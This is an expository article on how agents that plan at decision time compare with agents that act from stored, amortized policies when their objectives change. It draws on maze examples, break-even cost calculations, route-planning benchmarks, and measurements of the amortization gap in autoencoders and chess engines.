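# Runtime search and amortized policies when an agent's objectives change

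## Planning at the moment of decision and acting from stored policies

In artificial intelligence and psychology, an agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a robot or a rat. Its two broad ways of choosing are to work out the consequences of its options when a decision arrives and to look up an answer stored from earlier learning. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, has methods of both kinds, and psychologists draw a similar line between goal-directed behavior and habit. Looking up an answer is faster and takes less computation than working one out. The two ways also differ in what happens when the agent's objective changes. The objective is what the agent is supposed to achieve, and researchers usually write it as a reward function that scores states or outcomes.

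### A maze with four boxes

In their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) show the difference with a rat in a small maze. The rat starts at a fork, S1. A left turn leads to a second fork, S2, and a right turn to a third, S3. Each of these two forks leads to two boxes of food. The left and right boxes are worth 0 and 4 at S2, and 2 and 3 at S3.

One kind of rat knows where each turn leads and what each box is worth. Its knowledge of the turns is a world model, a component that predicts what follows from an action, whatever the objective. Its knowledge of what the boxes are worth is a reward model. (Sutton and Barto include both in the environment model, but separating them helps when studying changing objectives.) A planner is the procedure that combines the two models. Here it simulates the four routes, finds returns of 0, 4, 2 and 3, and picks left, then right.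 Doing this at the moment of decision is called runtime search.

Another kind of rat has run the maze many times and kept only a number for each turn at each fork, its estimate of the best return it can still get after that turn. Its estimates for left and right are 4 and 3 at S1, 0 and 4 at S2, and 2 and 3 at S3. These numbers form a value function, and at each fork the rat takes the turn with the larger number. A rat can also store only a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions, such as left at S1, right at S2 and right at S3. If learning the policy took a lot of work and using it takes little, the policy is amortized, a term borrowed from accounting, where it means spreading a cost over many uses.

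Now the box to the right of S2 drops from 4 to 1. The best route is now to go right twice, for a return of 3.

| Component | What it holds | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Where each of six turns leads | All six entries correct |
| Reward model | 0, 4, 2, 3 | One entry wrong: the 4 should be 1 |
| Action values | Six numbers | Two wrong: left at S1 and right at S2 should both be 1 |
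| Policy | One turn for each fork | One wrong: the turn at S1 |

Most of the policy is still correct. Turning right is still better at S2, by 1 to 0. But the one wrong entry is for the fork that every run passes through.

The components also differ in how the rat can repair them. Sutton and Barto imagine someone placing the rat directly in the changed box, where it finds the smaller meal. A rat with the two models corrects one number, and its next simulation gives the new route, even though it has not walked from the start to that box since the change. A rat with stored values gains nothing from the visit, because nothing in its memory connects the box to the turns that lead there, so it has to run the maze again. Suppose it learns by Q-learning, a common rule that moves each stored value toward the reward just received plus the best stored value at the next fork. If it replaces old values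 outright, the first run corrects the number for right at S2, the second corrects the number for left at S1, and the rat turns right at S1 only on the third. If it moves each value halfway, it makes three poor runs before it switches. In a longer maze, the correction moves back only one fork per run.

### Trees, horizons and stored values

Four routes are few enough to try them all, but a chess program has far too many possible continuations, so it usually relies on tree search. It builds a tree of continuations from the current position, scores the positions at the tips, and carries those scores back to the root to pick the best move. Sutton and Barto credit one version, Monte Carlo tree search, with most of the rise of computer Go from weak amateur play in 2005 to grandmaster level in 2015. On each pass, the program follows a path down the existing tree, favoring moves that have scored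 well while still trying others. It adds a new position at the edge, plays the game out from there with a quick and simple policy, and uses the result to update the scores of the moves along the path. It repeats this until time runs out, then makes its move. It typically discards most of the scores afterward because they apply only to the decision it just made.

Control engineers plan at decision time using model predictive control. The controller observes the current state and uses its model to find the sequence of, for example, ten actions with the greatest predicted reward. It carries out only the first action, observes the resulting state, and plans again from there. Because each plan starts from a real observation, small errors in the model are less likely to accumulate. The number of steps in the plan, called the horizon, limits how far ahead the controller can find rewards. In the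 maze, a horizon of two covers everything, but a horizon of one finds no reward on either side of S1, so the controller has no reason to turn either way. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) treats planning at decision time as an instance of model predictive control, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents model predictive control as a form of search, so the two traditions describe much the same activity.

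Planners that cannot search all the way to the end often use a stored value function to evaluate the states where the search stops. This blurs the distinction between searching and storing. For example, a rat might have a horizon of one, a corrected reward model, and old stored values of 4 for reaching S2 and 3 for reaching S3. It still goes left after searching, because the old values favor S2.

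In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) give a practical sense of how much a planner can rely on stored values. They studied MuZero, a DeepMind system that runs tree search over a learned model, guided by a learned policy and value function. When they replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which expands all moves evenly and uses the value function without the policy, performance dropped sharply, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent using breadth-first search did substantially worse than the stored policy alone. They think the likely cause is that the stored values are poor for moves the policy rarely makes. The objective stayed the same in all these tests, and a new objective would also make the values inaccurate for moves the policy makes often.

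An agent can have a world model without searching at runtime. Sutton and Barto distinguish decision-time planning from background planning, in which the agent uses its model between decisions to improve a stored policy or value function. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, makes a similar distinction among methods with learned models. After the reward changes, a background planner can retrain inside its model without acting in the real environment. Until it does, it acts on a stale policy, one trained for the old objective. Sutton and Barto recommend background planning where fast responses matter most. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two in such domains. Background planning performed better in the classical versions of the algorithms, but in the modern versions decision-time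 planning could perform as well or better, including when the agent had to transfer its learning to a new task.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, describes the same contrast in terms that reach beyond reinforcement learning. A direct optimizer spends its computation on the case in front of it, looking for the best response to that case. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from cases to good responses and afterwards only applies the mapping. Readers found faults in the formulas that Millidge first gave for the two. The notation of Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, offers a cleaner start. Write $J_g(a; x)$ for how well action $a$ serves objective $g$ in situation $x$. Direct optimization solves

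$$a_g^*(x) = \arg\max_{a} \; J_g(a; x)$$

afresh for every $x$ that the agent meets. Amortized optimization solves

$$\theta_g^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\,J_g(\pi_\theta(x); x)\,\big]$$

once, in training, and from then on the agent does $\pi_{\theta_g^*}(x)$. The unknown in the first problem is an action. In the second it is $\theta$, the adjustable parameters of a policy $\pi_\theta$ (the weights of a neural network, for instance), and the policy has to do well on average over $p$, the distribution of situations that training covers. Amos minimizes a cost where these lines maximize a score. He also allows a different training method for the second problem, fitting the policy to a stock of solutions found earlier by other means.

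Direct and amortized optimizers respond differently to a changed objective because they use the objective $g$ at different times. A direct optimizer evaluates $g$ when it chooses an action. An amortized optimizer uses $g$ during training, and afterwards $g$ affects its actions only through the trained parameters $\theta$. Amos's definition of a fully amortized model includes the condition that it does not access the objective at all. If $g$ is replaced with another objective $h$, the direct optimizer solves the same kind of problem with a different score, while the amortized optimizer needs another round of training.

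Amortization makes solving problems faster. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. Amortized solutions often lose some quality even when the objective stays the same, because one mapping has to serve every case. Researchers call this loss the amortization gap.

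Many systems fall in between. Amos calls a model semi-amortized if it uses the objective while computing its answer, for example by starting from a learned guess and improving it over several steps. The rat with stored action values is also hard to classify. At each fork it compares the values and takes the action with the largest, which is an argmax at the moment of decision, but it learned those values under the old reward. An agent that maximizes at run time is therefore easy to redirect only if the score it maximizes changes with the objective.

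### Two claims about changing objectives

This suggests a hypothesis with two parts. First, an existing system is easier to retarget to a different objective if it searches than if it acts from a stored policy. Second, changing objectives select for search, so agents whose objectives keep changing will tend to search, while agents with one fixed objective will tend to use heuristics specific to it.

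The maze example supports the claim about retargeting, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* lists quick adaptation among the main advantages of planning at decision time, provided the model is accurate. The new objective must also be expressed in a form the planner can use, which is easy to overlook in a maze where the objective is a list of four numbers. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports on planners that search inside a learned world model for a way to reach a given goal. With the originally published objective, success fell from 94% for goals at an offset of 25 steps to 26% at 100 steps. With a learned estimate of how reachable the goal was, success was 98% at both distances, so the model had not been limiting the planner. On a different trained model, whose predictions drifted further from real observations, success was only 34%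 with the learned estimate and 70% with a cruder measure of distance. Retargeting a planner can therefore involve additional learning.

The distinction between planning and acting from stored policies bears on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. The thesis is easiest to picture for an agent that keeps its competence in a world model and a planner, and its goal in a separate, replaceable reward function. If most of an agent's competence instead lies in policies and values that training shaped around one goal, the agent may lose much of that competence when its goal changes. Millidge raises this difficulty in an essay on orthogonality.

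The claim about selection does not follow from the claim about retargeting. Search might be the easiest thing to redirect and still not be selected, if retraining takes little time and compute or if a single goal-conditioned policy, one that takes the objective as an input, covers every objective that comes up. "Select" can also refer to at least three different processes. Designers may choose a planner because they expect the objective to change, an engineering decision that estimates of time and compute directly inform. A training process may produce search inside a network to which nobody added a planner, which would be internal search. Or evolution, or an animal's own learning, may favor planning over habit in a changeable world. Sutton and Barto suggest, though only in passing, that goal-directed control was probably a major advance in the evolution of animal intelligence. Evidence for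 one of these processes does not carry over to the others. For example, the fact that an engineer can easily add a tree search to an agent does not show whether gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights, would ever find one.

Definitions need the most care in the case of trained networks, because whether a network "searches" can depend on the definition used. A commenter on the forum post *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's distinction, quotes a strict definition: a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. An optimizer that was itself produced by training is a mesa-optimizer, and the commenter asks whether "direct optimizer" means the same thing. It does not, since a chess program with a hand-written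 search is a direct optimizer that no training process produced. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a looser definition of planning, which does not require an explicit world model.

A change in objectives is different from a change in dynamics. Suppose the four boxes keep their contents but someone rebuilds the maze so that left from S1 now leads to S3. The reward model is still right, but the world model is wrong, so a rat that plans with the old model turns left at S1, just as a rat with the old policy does. Search had an advantage in the original example because only the rewards changed.

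How often objectives change is also separate from how new each one is. If the best box alternates every morning between the same two places, the objective changes constantly but is never new, and a rat can handle it with two stored policies and a cue for which one to use. The reward might instead change once in ten years to something no rat has met before. No stored policy will fit, but relearning once a decade takes little effort overall. The case for search looks strongest when unfamiliar objectives arrive so fast that a stored policy becomes outdated before it has saved as much effort as it took to learn. The small maze understates how much difficulty novelty can cause, because any objective there comes down to one of four routes, which a rat could memorize, while a maze with twenty forks in a row has 1,048,576 routes.

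Finally, an agent may be told the new objective or may have to infer it. The rat placed in the changed box has in effect been told. Without that visit, a planning rat goes left and then right as before, finds the smaller meal, and changes course on the next run. It makes one poor run, while the rat with stored values makes two or three, so planning gives a smaller advantage than when the change is announced. If instead the box worth 2 rises to 6, neither rat notices until it happens to explore on the right-hand side, because even the planning rat is searching with an outdated reward model.

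## Cost calculations on how long an objective must last for a stored policy to pay

A stored policy pays for itself once it has saved more effort than it took to build. Suppose that search costs $p$ per decision, that a stored policy costs a smaller amount $q$ per decision, and that building the policy costs $B$. Over $n$ decisions under one objective, search costs $pn$ and the stored policy costs $B + qn$. The policy is cheaper when

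$$B + qn < pn, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad n > \frac{B}{p-q}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even reuse, the number of decisions the objective has to last. The three costs can be in seconds of processor time, arithmetic operations or dollars, as long as they all use the same unit.

As an invented example, if $B$ is 1,000,000, $p$ is 100 and $q$ is 1, a stored policy saves 99 per decision and breaks even after about 10,101 decisions. For an objective that lasts 1,000 decisions, the total is 100,000 with search and 1,001,000 with a stored policy. For one that lasts 100,000 decisions, the total is 10 million with search and 1.1 million with a stored policy. The value of $q$ hardly matters here, since even setting it to zero would only lower the break-even point to 10,000 decisions.

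An agent often doesn't know how long its objective will last. It can limit wasted computation by using search for the first 10,101 decisions and building the policy only then. In the worst case, the objective changes just after the build, and the agent has used about 2 million units of computation when search alone would have used about 1 million. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who has to choose between renting and buying without knowing how many days of skiing are left. However long the objective lasts, the agent uses at most about twice the computation it would have used if it had known the lifetime in advance.

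### One policy for many objectives

Instead of searching or building a new policy for each objective, the agent could train one goal-conditioned policy for a whole family of objectives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this shared policy takes 20 million units of compute to build, as much as 20 separate policies, and 2 units per decision to use. The agent will face 1,000 objectives from the family and make 1,000 decisions under each, for a million decisions in all.

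| Method | Building | Using | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 1,000 separate policies | 1 billion | 1 million | 1.001 billion |
| One shared policy | 20 million | 2 million | 22 million |

Separate policies are the worst choice by a factor of ten, because no objective lasts anywhere near 10,101 decisions. Amortization still works with a shared policy, which is the best choice. The shared policy breaks even with search after 20,000,000/98, or about 204,000, decisions. Decisions under every objective in the family count toward that total, so the break-even point is the same whether the objective changes every thousand decisions or at every one.

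The result in this example depends heavily on the 20 million needed to build the shared policy. If the family were so varied that building it took more than 98 million, search would take less in total. Novel objectives can also make the shared policy worse than search. If every hundredth objective falls outside the family and forces the agent to build the shared policy again, each hundred objectives take 20.2 million with shared policies and 10 million by search, even though objectives change as often as before. An agent that can do both does better by keeping the shared policy for the 990 familiar objectives and using search on the 10 unfamiliar ones, which takes about 23 million in total.

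### Road maps whose costs change

Route planning is a good test of this reasoning with real numbers. Its standard methods all find the exact shortest route, so they can be compared on computing time alone, and researchers have timed them on the same map. The map of junctions and roads corresponds to the world model. The objective is the metric, which assigns each stretch of road a weight such as travel time, distance or toll. A decision is one query for the best route between two points.

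Dijkstra's algorithm answers a route query by search alone, so a new metric requires no preparation. It works outward from the start, repeatedly taking the nearest unprocessed junction and checking whether the roads from it give a shorter way to neighboring junctions, until it reaches the destination. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) reports that on a map of Western Europe with 18 million junctions, a query between random points examined 9.3 million junctions and took 2.2 seconds on average.

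Contraction hierarchies move most of that work into a build. The build ranks the junctions by importance and removes them one at a time, starting with the least important. Whenever the shortest route between two neighbors ran through the removed junction, the build adds a shortcut of the same length between them. A query then searches from both ends at once and moves only to more important junctions, which leaves about 280 to examine. Hub labels go further and eliminate the map search by storing each junction's distances to a set of hubs. The hubs are chosen so that any two junctions share one on the shortest route between them, and a query compares their two lists. The extreme case is a table of the distances between all pairs of junctions.

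The build and query times below are from Bast and colleagues, for one processor core. The last column applies the break-even formula to them.

| Method | Build | Average query | Memory | Queries to break even with Dijkstra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | none | 2.2 s | 0.4 GiB | |
| Contraction hierarchies | 5 min | 110 µs | 0.4 GiB | about 140 |
| Hub labels | 37 min | 0.56 µs | 18.8 GiB | about 1,000 |
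| Hub labels, slower build | 60 h | 0.25 µs | 17.7 GiB | about 98,000 |
| Full table (estimated) | 145.5 h | 0.06 µs | 1.2 million GiB | about 239,000 |

A contraction hierarchy is worth building even if the metric lasts for only a few hundred queries. A method that stores more takes longer to justify when the alternative is one that stores less. Hub labels, for example, need about 18 million queries to overtake contraction hierarchies. The full table would save time overall after about 239,000 queries if a machine had enough memory to hold it, which would be more than a petabyte. All these thresholds are somewhat too low for typical use because they are based on random pairs of points, which tend to be far apart. Most real queries are local, as Bast and colleagues note, and Dijkstra's algorithm handles short trips much faster than long ones.

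All these methods store shortcuts and distances for one metric, so a driver who wants the shortest route instead of the fastest needs a different set. Customizable route planning splits the build into two parts. The first uses only the map, which it cuts into nested cells with few roads crossing between them. It then lays out shortcuts across each cell between the junctions on its boundary, without assigning them weights. The second part, called customization, computes the weights for a given metric, starting with the smallest cells. Only this part has to run again for a new metric. Bast and colleagues report that it takes about 370 milliseconds on 12 cores, and 36 milliseconds on graphics processors.

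Contraction hierarchies can be split in the same way. The build ranks junctions by how the map divides into regions, and adds every shortcut that any metric might need. Suppose that the only way from V to W is through a minor junction U, with 3 minutes from V to U and 4 from U to W. The shortcut from V to W then costs 7 minutes. If the driver cares about tolls, and the two stretches cost nothing and €2, the same shortcut costs €2. The shortcut itself stays where it is. Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues (2025), in *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies*, compare the methods for two metrics on the map of Europe:

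| Method | Build, once per map | Update, time / distance | Query, time / distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | none | none | 2,359 / 1,973 ms |
| Contraction hierarchies | none | 109 / 726 s | 0.11 / 0.87 ms |
| Customizable route planning | 654 s | 1.05 / 1.04 s | 1.65 / 1.91 ms |
| Customizable hierarchies, basic update | 367 s | 0.58 / 0.58 s | 0.30 / 0.30 ms |
| Customizable hierarchies, full update | 367 s | 1.25 / 1.25 s | 0.14 / 0.18 ms |

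The builds and updates used several cores at once and the queries used one, so dividing one column by another would understate the computation the updates need. Bläsius and colleagues also give single-core update times of 4.09 seconds for the basic update and 10.76 seconds for the full one. Each Dijkstra search takes 2.36 seconds, so the basic update saves time overall by the second query and the full update by the fifth. The full update takes about 41,000 queries to save time over the basic one. Even if the build kept all 16 cores busy throughout, it would use at most as much core time as about 2,500 Dijkstra searches, and every later metric benefits from it.

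Search from scratch is the better choice in only a few cases here. Farhan and Koehler (2026), in *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing*, say that customization is typically not worthwhile if each query has its own metric, which fits a break-even point between two and five. Customization works well when the same metrics recur, and a system with only a few metrics can keep a customized copy of each in memory. They also discuss patching the stored data for an old metric instead of updating all of it. This helps only if very few roads have changed cost, so it suits a road closure better than a switch from time to distance.

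This method uses both search and storage. A customized query still searches roughly a thousand junctions, and it can use any metric. The build stores information about the map, so a new metric doesn't make it obsolete. When objectives change, it seems worth storing whatever they have in common, because a good store of that information leaves an agent much less searching to do.

Roads make this unusually easy, though, because a few junctions are enough to separate one large region from another. Bast and colleagues warn that most of these methods are hardly faster than Dijkstra's algorithm on some other kinds of network. The objectives also all have the same form, a weight for each stretch of road that is added up along the route, so a metric with completely new numbers can still fit the stored shortcuts. A traffic jam changes the world rather than what the driver wants, but the software treats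 it as one more metric. A new road does not fit the stored shortcuts, because it changes the map.

An objective of a different form is harder to accommodate. For example, a driver may want to count the time lost turning at junctions, which isn't included in the cost of each stretch of road. Bläsius and colleagues say that adapting Dijkstra's algorithm to new requirements is generally much easier than adapting the customizable hierarchy. They suggest using the distances already stored for the simpler objective to speed up the adapted search. A distance that ignores turns never exceeds the true cost of the trip, so the search can use it to identify unpromising directions and still find the best route. Stored distances remain usable in the same way after a traffic jam, as long as costs have only gone up.

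### Training compute and search compute in Hex and chess

Longer training can improve a learned policy, and a program can combine the policy with any amount of search, but the break-even formula treats a stored policy as something an agent either has or lacks. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training and search can replace each other in Hex, a game where two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards of different sizes using AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself with the help of tree search. On the 9×9 board, he took networks from various stages of training and let them search trees of between 1 and 512 positions per move. With a tree of one position, the program plays from the network's stored policy.

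Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold reduction in search compute at the same playing strength, until no search was left to remove. Jones had expected compute to be much more effective when used for search, and was surprised that training could replace it so easily. His explanation is that search has to find a good answer for only one position, while training has to improve the answers for all of them.

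The exchange rate can be combined with the lifetime of the objective. Let $C$ be the compute spent on training, $s$ the search compute per move, and $N$ the number of moves that the objective lasts. Since $\log_{10} 15$ is about 1.18, Jones's rate means that $s$ is proportional to $C^{-1.18}$ at a fixed strength. The total, $C + Ns$, is smallest when

$$C = 1.18\,Ns,$$

so a little over half of all compute should go to training. If the objective lasts ten times as long, the best amount of training rises by a factor of about 2.9 and the best amount of search per move falls by a factor of about 3.5. Longer-lasting objectives therefore shift the balance toward storage gradually, with no sharp threshold. This calculation assumes that each new objective requires training from scratch and that the rate holds well beyond the board on which Jones measured it. His own objective never changed, since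 every program was trying to win at Hex.

Later work supports parts of this account. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength also rises predictably with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. That result doesn't cover runtime search, which Braun (2026) examined in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* by rating one trained chess network on the Elo scale at different amounts of search. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts the result of a match.

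| Searches per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The first hundred searches add about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds fewer than 140. Braun estimates that training took about 100 billion simulated lines of play, as much search as a million moves at the highest setting. A program that plays only a few thousand games under its objective would therefore do more search in training than in all its games, even if it searches very deeply.

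Language model developers face a similar choice between training a model for longer and sampling more answers from it. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) find in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that how a model should be trained depends on the number of samples planned for each question.

### Errors, delay and data

All these calculations can mislead if they use the wrong measure of computation. Braun trained a small chess network to imitate one 13 times its size, and the small network played as well as the larger one when it had 850 searches per move to the larger one's 64. Those two budgets require the same amount of arithmetic inside the networks. But the rest of the program also takes time, so in equal running time the small network completed only 186 searches and stayed 166 points behind.

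The break-even formula also assumes that both methods choose equally well. This is true for exact route planners, but a learned policy often has an amortization gap. If the harm from its extra mistakes averages $e$ per decision, measured in the same unit as the compute, the break-even reuse becomes $B/(p-q-e)$. In the first example, an $e$ of 50 doubles the break-even reuse to about 20,400 decisions, and with an $e$ of 99 or more the stored policy never breaks even, however long the objective lasts. Search also makes mistakes when its horizon is short or its world model is wrong, and $e$ can then be negative. Estimating $e$ is hard because it requires deciding how much computation it is worth using to avoid a lost game or a late delivery.

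A robot that is about to fall over cannot wait two seconds for a good plan, even if search takes less computation overall. Building a stored policy also takes time, and the objective may change before the build finishes. Farhan and Koehler mention that reported travel times may be updated every few minutes. Suppose they change every five minutes and a busy service answers 1,000 queries a second. It would answer 300,000 queries between updates, far more than the 140 or so needed to justify a contraction hierarchy. But if the build took 726 seconds, as it does for the distance metric, the travel times would change twice before it finished. Until a build is done, the service must either search or use stale routes.

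The cost $B$ is usually measured in computation, but learning a policy also takes data. A route planner is given the new cost of every road, but an agent that has to discover a new reward by trial and error makes poor decisions while it learns, as the rat with stored values did in the maze. Braun's network learned from 3.25 million games, which were easy to generate because a computer can play chess against itself using only the rules. A robot or a medical program would have to get its experience in the real world, unless it had a world model good enough to practice in. Search needs that model too, and $p$ leaves out the cost of learning it. If that cost is $M$, search costs $M + pn$, but one model can serve every objective for as long as the world itself stays the same. In the example with 1,000 objectives, search would still cost less than separate policies even if $M$ were 900 million.

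## Measurements of the amortization gap under a fixed objective

The break-even formula depends on how much worse a stored policy's choices are than those made by search. Part of this difference, called the amortization gap, exists even when the objective is fixed. Researchers have measured it in image-generating models and board-game programs.

### Two sources of error in a variational autoencoder

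A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to generate data, such as pictures of handwritten digits, from a short list of hidden numbers. Training requires working backward from a picture to the hidden numbers that could have produced it. The exact answer is a probability distribution that takes far too long to compute, so the method approximates it with a distribution from a simple family, usually one bell curve per hidden number. An optimizer could find the best member of the family for each picture separately. To save time, the method amortizes this work with a second network, called the encoder, which maps each picture to a member of the family in one pass.

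Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the resulting error in two. Let $\log p(x)$ be the log probability that the model gives to picture $x$, and let $\mathcal{L}[q]$ be the estimate of it that an approximate answer $q$ yields. The estimate is never too high, and it is exact when $q$ is. If $q$ is the encoder's answer and $q^*$ is the best member of the family for that picture, then

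$$\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q] = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

The approximation gap arises because no distribution in the variational family matches the true posterior exactly. The amortization gap is the additional error that arises because the same network produces the distribution for every image, and its output for a given image is not the best distribution in the family.

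To find $q^*$, Cremer and colleagues ran an optimizer on each picture until the estimate stopped improving. Because this was slow, they used only 1,000 pictures from each of the two easier collections and 100 from the hardest. They reported the results in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

| Pictures | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Simple | 1.43 | 1.34 |
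| Handwritten digits | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing | Simple | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Clothing | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Simplified color photographs | Simple | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| Simplified color photographs | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On digits, the two gaps are about the same size. On photographs, the encoder causes most of the error, and nearly all of it with the flexible family.

The amortization gap depends strongly on the size of the encoder. Widening the encoder's layers from 200 units to 500 cut the gap on clothing pictures from 4.22 to 3.09. In a test on digits, Cremer and colleagues kept a trained generator and gave it a new encoder with no hidden layers, which can compute only a linear function. The amortization gap was then 43.22, and the approximation gap was 1.91. But a larger encoder fits its training pictures too closely. On clothing pictures that it had not trained on,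 the larger encoder gave worse answers than a smaller one paired with a more flexible family, although the two models described those pictures about equally well.

These proportions may not carry over to agents. Chess positions don't adapt to the program playing them, but the generator trains alongside the approximation and adapts to it, which shrinks the approximation gap and raises the encoder's share of the error.

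### The gap for an agent, and a straight line

For an agent, let $J_g(a; x)$ again be how well action $a$ serves objective $g$ in situation $x$. Let $a^*$ be the best action there is, $\hat a$ the best action that a search finds for this situation, and $\pi(x)$ the policy's action. Then

$$J_g(a^*; x) - J_g(\pi(x); x) = \big[J_g(a^*; x) - J_g(\hat a; x)\big] + \big[J_g(\hat a; x) - J_g(\pi(x); x)\big].$$

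The first bracket is the value that the search itself misses, perhaps because its horizon is short, and the second is the amortization gap. In chess, nobody knows $a^*$ for most positions, so researchers can measure only the gap, and its size depends on how much computation the search uses. The gap can be negative if the policy is good and the search is poor.

A small example shows this gap separately from the damage caused by a new objective. Suppose the inputs are 0, 1 and 2, the best outputs are 0, 1 and 4, and the loss is the squared distance from the best output. Direct optimization handles each input separately, so its loss is zero. If the policy has to be a straight line, the line with the smallest average loss is $2x - \tfrac13$.

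| Input | Best output | Line's output | Loss | New best output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/9 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 1 | 1 | 5/3 | 4/9 | −1 | 64/9 |
| 2 | 4 | 11/3 | 1/9 | −4 | 529/9 |
| Average | | | 2/9 | | 22 |

The average loss of 2/9 is the amortization gap, since the line was fitted to this objective. If the objective changes so that the best outputs are 0, −1 and −4, the same line loses 22 on average. Refitting gives the best straight line for the new objective, $-2x + \tfrac13$, which again loses 2/9. The other $21\tfrac79$ of the original line's loss therefore comes from using a stale policy.

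A policy that fit the original objective better would not have helped. The curve $x^2$ passes through all three of the original points, so its amortization gap is zero, but its loss after the change is 22⅔, slightly more than the line's. Measurements under a fixed objective therefore do not show how well a policy will perform under a new one.

### What search adds in Go and chess

Google DeepMind (2017) announced that AlphaGo Zero had learned Go from random play against itself and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a champion. The program combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) cites developers' data that put the program with search about 2,000 Elo points above the same network choosing moves directly. A 400-point Elo lead means scoring ten points for each one conceded, so the network alone would score about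 one point in 100,000 games against the full program. Gaps that large are estimated through games against opponents of intermediate strength rather than from a direct match of that length.

The gap varies a lot from task to task. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, compares play with and without search at successive stages of training. Search helped throughout in both Go and the video game Ms. Pacman, but longer searches added much more in Go. When Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero on eight tasks, using search in the final test helped only slightly in most of them, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum.

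Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough attempt to replace search in chess with a stored function, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the evaluations. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted evaluation. Almost every new game soon reaches positions not in the training data, so memorized positions can't account for the transformer's strength.

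Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included two engines trained by self-play, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero. Each engine has a policy network that proposes a move and a value network that scores positions. In the middle column of the table, the engine builds no search tree and only scores the position after each legal move.

| Program | Policy alone | Scoring each legal move | With search |
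|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish | | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish itself) |

The transformer finished 412 points below its teacher. For the other two programs, search added 693 and 566 points over the policy alone, or 478 and 440 over scoring the position after each move, which is already a search one move deep. The gain also depends on the amount of search. Both engines ran 400 simulations per move, and the network Braun trained kept gaining points far beyond that. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading much into comparisons between rows, since the programs differ in their training and in the game history they receive.

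Some of the transformer's mistakes come from information missing from its training data. Stockfish can distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five, but the data recorded both as a 100% chance of winning. In a completely won position, the transformer could therefore switch between winning plans without finishing any of them, and Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to prevent this. Their network was also slow, so it lacked the usual saving from amortization. They describe it as impractical for computer tournaments that limit computation.

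In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer around the geometry of the board and trained it on games that Leela Chess Zero had played with search. Its policy alone reaches 2,374, compared with 2,299 on the same scale for the 2024 transformer, and uses about one fifty-sixth as much arithmetic per move. Scoring each legal move raises its rating to 2,466.

A better network does not necessarily close the gap by the full amount of its improvement, because search can use the better network too. Chessformer gained 278 points as a policy alone over an older Leela network of similar size, and it added over 100 points to the full engine with search. The two gains come from different tournaments, and points are harder to gain near the top of the scale, but the stored policy seems to have closed only part of the gap.

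Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, suggest two reasons why imitating a search leaves a gap. First, the network learns how often the search visited each move, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player who will not be searching on the next turn either. Second, a network playing without search makes different moves from a searching program, so it reaches positions that its training covered less well. Measuring the gap on the searcher's positions may therefore underestimate it.

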